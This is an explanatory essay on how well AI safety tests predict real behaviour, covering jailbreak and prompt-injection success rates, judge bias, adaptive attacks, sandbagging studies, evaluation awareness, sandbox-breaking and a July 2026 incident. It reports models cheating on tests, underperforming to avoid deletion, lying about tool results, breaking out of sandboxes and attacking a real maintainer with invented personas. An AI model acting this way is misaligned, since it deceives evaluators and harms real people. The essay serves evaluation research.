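The tester estimates $\alpha$ from the first $n$ tries, and a small value means many requests are very resistant. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a success rate of 50% within 100 tries would rise to 80% within 1,000. If all requests were equally vulnerable, it would rise to 99.9%. In experiments, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average. The estimate of $\alpha$ applies only to the attack, model, judge and type of request used to produce it.

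The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger, because some attacks' success rates grow faster than others'. When Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, one attack that did worse than another with a single try had overtaken it by 15 tries. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend choosing the number of tries before testing, which stops a developer from picking the most flattering number afterwards.

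A comparison between two models still holds if attackers get more attempts against the model that does better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) relays results in which attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts on Claude Opus 5. Extra attempts can only raise a success rate, so Opus's lead would have been wider if attackers had been limited to one attempt on it too.

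Other conditions can matter just as much. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads) never worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Buyers have often lacked the details needed to account for such differences. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one type of tool, and Google gave no prompt-injection results.

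### Prompts that are not harmful and judges that are not neutral

Even when two attack success rates share a threat model, they can mislead if the requests don't fit the stated goals. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, and reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often on "political activities", at over 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would clearly be allowed in two. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, without asking it to produce any. The high rate is therefore a poor measure of how easily attackers can get prohibited political help.

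The judge can introduce a bias of its own, even if it is fairly accurate. Let $t$ be the true success rate, $d$ the share of harmful answers that the judge detects, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. With one try per goal, the rate it reports is on average

$$d\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

Suppose attacks on system A truly succeed 10% of the time and attacks on system B 12% of the time. The judge detects 90% of harmful answers from both, but it wrongly flags 10% of A's safe answers and 2% of B's. The measured success rates are $0.9\times0.10+0.1\times0.90 = 18\%$ for A and $0.9\times0.12+0.02\times0.88 = 12.6\%$ for B, so A looks worse even though it is safer.

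A tester who knows the judge's error rates for each system can undo the bias by subtracting $f$ from the reported rate and dividing by $d-f$, which recovers 10% and 12%. Overall accuracy isn't enough for this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the judge is 80% accurate on two equally vulnerable systems but reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears safer. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the same jailbreak on two Anthropic models with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With an AI judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. If both judges were meant to detect the same thing, at least one ranked the models in the wrong order.

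The more tries an attack gets, the more harmless answers are wrongly flagged as harmful. This seems to have mattered in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where an attack that draws up to 10,000 answers per request had the highest success rate of the methods compared. It fell to last place after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

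That correction may go too far. It uses the chance that a single flagged answer is harmful, but an attacker with 20 flagged answers needs only one to be harmful. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged answers for each request, which would help distinguish false alarms from working attacks.

### When a failed attack is evidence of safety

Red teamers often fail, and developers cite those failures as evidence that a model is safe. Kaur shows that their value depends on two probabilities. One is $q_1$, the chance that the attack would succeed against an unsafe model, and the other is $q_0$, the chance that it would succeed against an acceptably safe one. The evidence from one failure, in bits, is

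$$\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|.$$

Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. The table uses Kaur's illustrative probabilities, and the last column assumes the tester started with even odds.

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | Evidence from one failure | Remaining probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
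| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |

All three attacks break unsafe models 90% of the time, so they look equally powerful to someone who knows only that rate. The weaker two might also succeed against safe models, either because the judge flags harmless answers as harmful or because the success criteria are so loose that a general explanation of phishing counts as help with fraud. When such an attack fails, the tester learns little about whether the model is safe.

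The 3.17 bits of evidence from a discriminating attack come from the whole campaign, however many prompts it contains. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to provide as much evidence on whether the harm rate is 0.1% or half that. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one based on earlier answers, has run one trial. If the expert misunderstands how the safeguards work, all 100 may fail for the same reason. Counting them separately would turn 3.17 bits into 317 and greatly overstate the evidence. A second trial requires someone else to start without the first expert's notes, or a program to restart from a new random seed.

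Testers can estimate $q_1$ with a positive control, a reference model that they already know to be unsafe. If 18 of 20 campaigns break the reference model, $q_1$ is about 90%, and a failure to break the new model is some evidence that it is safe. If only two do, a failure against the new model may just mean that the attackers aren't good enough. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. A reference model with no safeguards is easy to break, so breaking it doesn't show that the same team could find a subtle weakness.

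Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. To be cautious, Kaur uses the highest plausible value, which gives a minimum for the strength of the evidence.

Even a long list of failed attacks is hard to interpret without a control. Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker will fail. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that an existing automated attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while a new one broke 6 with a budget of 25 queries. A developer who ran only the older attack would have missed at least 4 of the 6 weaknesses found by the newer one.

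### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is a weak test of a defence. The set usually contains attacks that worked on earlier models, and a defence can block these without being much better at stopping new ones. An adaptive attacker instead studies how the defence responds and changes the attack accordingly.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Adaptive human and automated attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, checked the attacks by hand, so lenient automated grading is unlikely to explain the difference.

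Other studies found similar results, though the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defences they tested more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. On another, the gap was 11.5 points.

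Some defences do hold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets against an adaptive AI attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a separate program that checked the model's responses before they reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The attacker's success against the defences that failed is a partial positive control, because it shows that the attacker was competent. A filter with a known flaw would have been a better control, because it would have shown whether the attacker could find the flaw. The 15,000 attacks also amount to far fewer than 15,000 independent trials, since the attacker learned from earlier rounds. A program can also check for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise every form of help with fraud.

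Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. A defence that fails after a week of expert effort may still stop most criminals. AISI has therefore recorded how long its experts need. Computer Weekly reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the AISI researcher Xander Davies (2025) gave figures of about five hours for biological misuse requests and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general capability hardly predicted its resistance, and attributed the gains to developers' work on safeguards.

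Hours of effort are easier to relate to a real attacker than a percentage, but they depend on who does the work and what they already know. A team that has broken one model may break the next one faster, even if the second model has better safeguards. Automated attackers avoid part of this problem because a tester can run the same program on every model and report the results at several budgets. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker was limited to 150 queries, and 66% at the largest budget.

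## Experiments on models that recognise or game tests

A model may adapt to the red teamers testing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a test, such as by failing questions about pathogens that the model could have answered. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model with evaluation awareness and the ability to deceive may look benign during testing and behave differently in use. It expects more capable models to conceal this better.

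A larger test does not solve the problem. Suppose a model does harm at rate $h_T$ when it takes a request for a test, and at rate $h_U$ when it takes the request for real use. It correctly recognises a share $a$ of test requests, and mistakes a share $b$ of real requests for tests. If the requests are otherwise alike, the harm rate in real use exceeds the measured rate by

$$(a-b)(h_U-h_T).$$

The number of test items does not appear in this formula. With $h_T = 0.1\%$, $h_U = 2\%$, $a = 90\%$ and $b = 10\%$, the test measures a harm rate of 0.29% on average, while the rate in real use is 1.81%. Increasing the number of prompts from 520 to 52,000 reduces the standard error of the measured rate from about 0.24 percentage points to 0.024, but the average measured rate is still 0.29%. Srivastava's limit on black-box tests covers an extreme version of this problem, in which the model misbehaves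 only on inputs that testers almost never produce.

The bias disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in tests and in real use ($a = b$), or if it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Evidence that a model recognises tests is therefore not enough to show that its score is wrong.

Gaming can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI caught models cheating on its tests of hacking ability, and it treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases. A configuration error made one test impossible to solve. The model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

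### Models trained to hide an ability

Sandbagging is hard to study in an ordinary model because nobody knows what the model would have scored without it. In 2024, two groups of researchers avoided this problem by training "password-locked" models, which show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers could use the password to measure the hidden abilities, then check whether a tester without the password would discover them.

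In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues generated a set of questions and used them to train models to hide specific knowledge. The models also underperformed on WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge that was not part of their training. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when instructed to, could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones. A normal score on general knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's low score on biological weapons reflects its actual ability.

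*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could recover abilities that a model had been trained to hide unless given a password. Training on a few high-quality examples of a task was often enough to bring back the full ability without the password. Training on one hidden ability could also bring back others, even ones locked with a different password. When the researchers had no examples but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards high-scoring answers) often worked too, but less reliably. This lower reliability is a serious limitation for the most dangerous capabilities, because nobody can write good examples of a task that no human expert can do.

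A password is also a much simpler reason to underperform than a real model might have. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. Such cases show that models can sandbag without being trained to, but they don't show that the methods used to unlock a password-locked model would work equally well on a model with its own reasons to hide its abilities.

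### Blind exercises and false alarms

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what to look for. In a blind exercise, one team trains the model and another investigates it without knowing what the first team did.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams to audit. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result does not show how much each contributed. The exercise also included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure false alarms.

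In AISI's exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared five models. Some had an ability hidden behind a password, and others were benign. A blue team then tried to work out which were which. The benign models were included so that accusing every model would count against the blue team.

The rules required a sandbagging model to have a real capability that it could hide. With the password, it had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task, and the difference had to be statistically significant over 100 questions under McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the two results differ. A 10-point gain is significant if the password turns 12 wrong answers right and 2 right answers wrong, but it could easily be due to chance if those numbers are 30 and 20.

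The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the benign ones. Black-box methods failed because the sandbaggers' answers looked like those of a weaker model. Probes, which require white-box access, were more promising, but simple versions reacted to other behaviours that the red team had trained into the models. Asking for better answers did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but training did, and it needed only a single correct demonstration of the task to restore the sandbaggers' full performance.

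However, training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. This is less of a problem for testers who only want to know what a model can do than for those who want to know whether it was hiding something. The researchers therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging before measuring capabilities. This training requires a way to update the model, which a developer can offer through a training service without releasing the weights.

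When sandbagging is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose that one model in 20 sandbags, and that a detector flags 90% of sandbaggers and 20% of honest models. A flagged model then has only a 19% chance of being a sandbagger, and an unflagged model has a 0.7% chance, so the detector is much better for clearing models than for accusing them.

The exercise may also have been harder than detecting sandbagging in current models. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so they did not need to reason in writing about when to do badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes this as probably too pessimistic for today's systems, whose written reasoning might reveal sandbagging. Written reasoning may become less revealing in future models. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but it also rated the model among its most capable at controlling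 what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model deliberately trained to sandbag would be a good positive control for such monitoring.

### How often models recognise a test

Needham and colleagues measured recognition directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a random sample from a test is rated higher than a random sample from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Leading models were also far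 better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

Later models notice tests more often. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) gave awareness rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning. During tests, some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. That research, by a laboratory called Neo Research, covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

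AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest recent figure. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI said in early December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and a model that notices may give the answers evaluators expect.

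The 96% figure measures how often the model considered whether it was being tested, which is not the same as concluding that it was. The figure also covers only tests, so it bears on $a$ but not $b$. A model that considers this in 96% of ordinary coding sessions too would have no special ability to tell them from tests. Needham and colleagues' design is more informative on this point because it included real use, although a model that can sort transcripts when asked may not do so unprompted during a task.

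### Saying so and representing it internally

Counting how often a model mentions a test can badly understate how often it recognises one. IAPS cites AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Someone relying on disclosures alone would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen sharply, although recognition had risen.

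A model can also write that a situation is simulated when it has no good reason to think so. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulations to replay a security incident that happened during AISI's testing in July 2026. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its written suspicion may therefore have been partly an excuse, in which case counting such statements as sincere beliefs would overstate its awareness of being tested.

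White-box methods look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. For the system card of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools (tools for reading a model's internal state) review each transcript from its automated behavioural audit. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

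The share of transcripts in which the model had some awareness of being tested could be considerably higher than 43%, because scores between 2 and 5 cover both weak evidence and awareness that seemed unconnected to anything the model did. The figure also does not show that awareness made the model behave better in 43% of transcripts. The judge inferred a connection from the readouts, and a model might have made the same choice without any suspicion. Establishing an effect requires running the same scenario with and without the belief that it is a test. According to cheema, the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that effect.

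### Experiments that change the belief

Some researchers have changed whether models believe they are being tested and observed the effect on their behaviour. Hobbhahn reported that removing evaluation awareness made models do more covert harm, while adding it made them do less. This pattern makes safety tests too optimistic, because models that recognise a test behave better than they otherwise would.

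In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to suppress its belief that it was being tested. They had first trained the model to add a harmless kind of annotation to its code more often in tests than in real use. After the alteration, the model wrote code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. Because the researchers knew how the model behaved in each setting, they could check that the method had recovered the right behaviour. With an ordinary model, a change in behaviour could also come from some other effect of disturbing its internals.

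Evaluators can tell a model that it is being tested without having access to its internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the blogger peralice tried this in a honeypot, a scenario built to tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by cheating on a task. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

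An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. For these models $h_U - h_T$ would be negative, and the tests made them look less safe than they were.

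Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the test's correct objective raised success rates substantially and naming an incorrect one lowered them. The largest gaps between testing and real use occurred in models that most often stated a wrong objective. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might, for instance, push past a warning because it expects credit for finishing the job.

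This may also explain why peralice's single line had such a large effect. It told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is close to naming the objective, though Fable 5.2 was not one of the six models in OpenAI's study. The association with wrong guesses does not prove that they caused OpenAI's gap, since the tests may have been harder than the real situations in ways the comparison missed. But the experiment shows that a model's idea of what testers want can change its score in either direction.

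### Why the sandbox scores are hard to interpret

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and systems an agent can reach. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened one and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

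One explanation is that Anthropic trained the model to respect the boundary, in which case it would also do so in real use. Another is that it learned to recognise this kind of test. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and otherwise broke out as often as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise 92% of the scenarios to score 3.1%. That combination would be a remarkable coincidence, but given the 96% from AISI's test, nobody can dismiss it by arguing that the model rarely thinks about evaluations.

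The white-box figure suggests a smaller role for awareness. If awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, as it seemed to in the audit, and always prevented a violation there, the rate would have fallen from 39% to about 22%. Something else would have to explain the other 19 points of the drop. This calculation assumes that the audit's rate applies to the sandbox and that the readouts caught every relevant case, and neither is certain. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% in the sandbox, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although its awareness score in the audit was seven points lower. This similarity also fits better with an improvement that both models share than with awareness alone.

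Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model, so peralice's results on Fable are relevant to Mythos too. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's full set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with unintended exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and take advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 did. If these results hold up, much of Fable's advantage over Opus is specific to honeypots.

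Anthropic and AISI both found later models less aggressive than Mythos 5 in replays of the July incident, but they disagree on whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A more decisive experiment would rerun the sandbox scenarios with that awareness suppressed. If the rate stayed near 3%, the improvement would be real, at least for situations like these, but if it climbed back towards 39%, the score would mostly reflect the model recognising the test.

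### How far realism and internal measurements help

Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. An agent may notice that a tool's responses are inconsistent or that a customer database contains implausible names, so AIAIAI.FYI advises people who build test environments to make these details realistic. In the example at the start of this section, cutting the share of recognised tests from 90% to 50% would raise the measured harm rate from 0.29% to 1.05%, which is much closer to the true rate of 1.81% but still more than 40% too low.

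Comparing test results with real use is a stronger remedy because it measures the bias directly, whatever its cause. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use for this purpose. A developer that knows the gap for one kind of decision can correct later test scores for it, if the next model responds to tests in the same way. But the method requires records of real use, which a new model does not yet have. It also works only for situations that arise often enough to compare. A company can learn from its logs how an agent handles a blocked file, but it would be too dangerous to collect a sample of real opportunities to sabotage a power grid.

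Internal measurements can cover those rarer situations, because a tester can stage them and suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested. These measurements require white-box access, which outsiders rarely have to a closed model. Testing them on planted behaviours validates them only partly, because a method that finds what researchers put into a model may miss what arose during ordinary training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, including models' limited ability to game evaluations.

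The experts disagreed about whether misbehaviour in honeypots is meaningful evidence. A sceptic can argue that a model attacking a target it believes is fictional is doing nothing worse than playing a violent video game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5's reasons for thinking its targets were simulated were often invalid, and a model that reasons this badly in a test could do the same when its targets are real people. This argument gives no support to relying on good behaviour in a scenario the model recognised, which shows only that the model can behave well when it suspects a test. Testers need one of the other methods to find out whether it behaves well the rest of the time.

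## Evidence from incidents and real use

A safety test has predictive validity if its results predict how a system behaves in real use. Researchers could check this by comparing how often a model misbehaves in tests with how often it misbehaves after release, but few can do so because developers keep the logs of real conversations private. The harms are also rare, so their rates are hard to estimate. A behaviour that occurs five times in 100,000 replies should appear about ten times in 200,000, but chance alone could produce anything from 4 to 17 cases. Developers revise system prompts and filters after release, so users may get a different product from the one tested. And because companies tend to hold back or retrain models that do badly on tests, nobody learns how those models would have behaved in use.

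### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has the logs of ChatGPT conversations, and its researchers have published work on tests built from them since December 2025. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues test a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, using GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They take a ChatGPT conversation up to one of the user's messages, discard the older model's reply, and have the new model write another. An AI grader checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the forecast for each kind is the share of replies that contain it. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecasts were.

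The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The study excluded business customers, the API and the coding agent Codex. The replays gave models few signs that they were being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replays as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and about 99% or more of the items in ordinary tests.

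The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
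| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays predicted the tripling in lies about tools. For the behaviors in the last three rows, they forecast lower rates than GPT-5.2's, but the actual rates were higher. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was 21 times as common as forecast.

Most errors were smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across all three models, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and those differences mostly persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about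 0.87 for the assumption that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues predicted that the replays would beat that assumption, but overall they did not. The replays were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. They did better on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were closer for 8 of 11. Developers most want to know about these changes, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much.

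To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model was the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from chance or the replay set-up, and most of the largest errors came from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the replays ran on different software from ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed.

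This kind of comparison cannot reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000, these errors alone would account for GPT-5.4's entire observed rate of extremist content, 4.6 per 100,000.

### How the usual tests did

The study also checked OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", tests made up of real requests that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI reports the results in its system cards and uses them in launch decisions. In 13 comparisons between successive models, the real rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these comparisons, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

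Three of the six misses were on extremism. The tests recorded a 0% failure rate for all four models, while the rate in use went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. In the other three, the test results and the rate in use moved in opposite directions. For example, GPT-5.2 failed fewer tests on sexual content than GPT-5.1 (3.9% against 6.6%) but produced more of it in use (88.7 per 100,000 replies against 53.0). The replays also got this comparison wrong.

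The tests are just as unreliable for judging which harms are most common. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the tests on violence and 6.7% of those on sexual content, yet in real use failures on sexual content were eight times as common. The test failure rate was about 1,200 times the real rate for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single correction factor would turn test scores into real rates. The test prompts can still help find weak points, but their results are a poor basis for claiming that users will see less of a harm.

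There is less evidence that replays are better at predicting the size of a rate. Replays were closer than estimates based on the Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count the result as confirmatory. They had also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. Their original forecasts, registered before the release, did not significantly beat either the tests or the previous model's rates.

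### Public chats, agents and rare failures

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to estimate how often five OpenAI models misbehaved. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11, which is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely connected to work by agents as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which involve little such work.

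Even OpenAI finds agents hard to replay, because an unreleased model could do damage if it had real tools. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a judge based on GPT-5.4 could not tell the simulation from the real thing. That is encouraging, but a forecast that came true would be stronger evidence.

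OpenAI also warns that its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. People are more likely to learn about such failures from incidents.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times. It had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting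 harm.

AISI knows how many runs there were because this happened during a test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be roughly 11% to 35%. But some of the nine runs were connected, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

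The rate was also measured under unusual conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes did the same with correct instructions, but the rate does not imply that one in five ordinary coding sessions would end in an attack.

### What the model said and what it did

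In their October analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, software condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real to this summary. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the agent whether an attack would harm a real person and whether attacking was within the scope of the test.

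After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its attack rate did not change, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 edits. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected an alignment test. The results also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

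An explicit order had much more effect than the facts. With an added section telling it not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is a large drop, but a 12% rate of ignoring a direct prohibition would be unacceptable in most jobs.

The replays were simulations, and Mythos 5 may have acted on a suspicion that the situation wasn't real, while taking the summary at face value when it answered questions. That would make its behaviour less alarming, but it wouldn't make its answers a better measure of that behaviour. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that a few facts about the maintainer were enough to stop the attack. A model's account of its conduct is a poor measure of what it does, so evaluators have to give it tools and watch how it acts.

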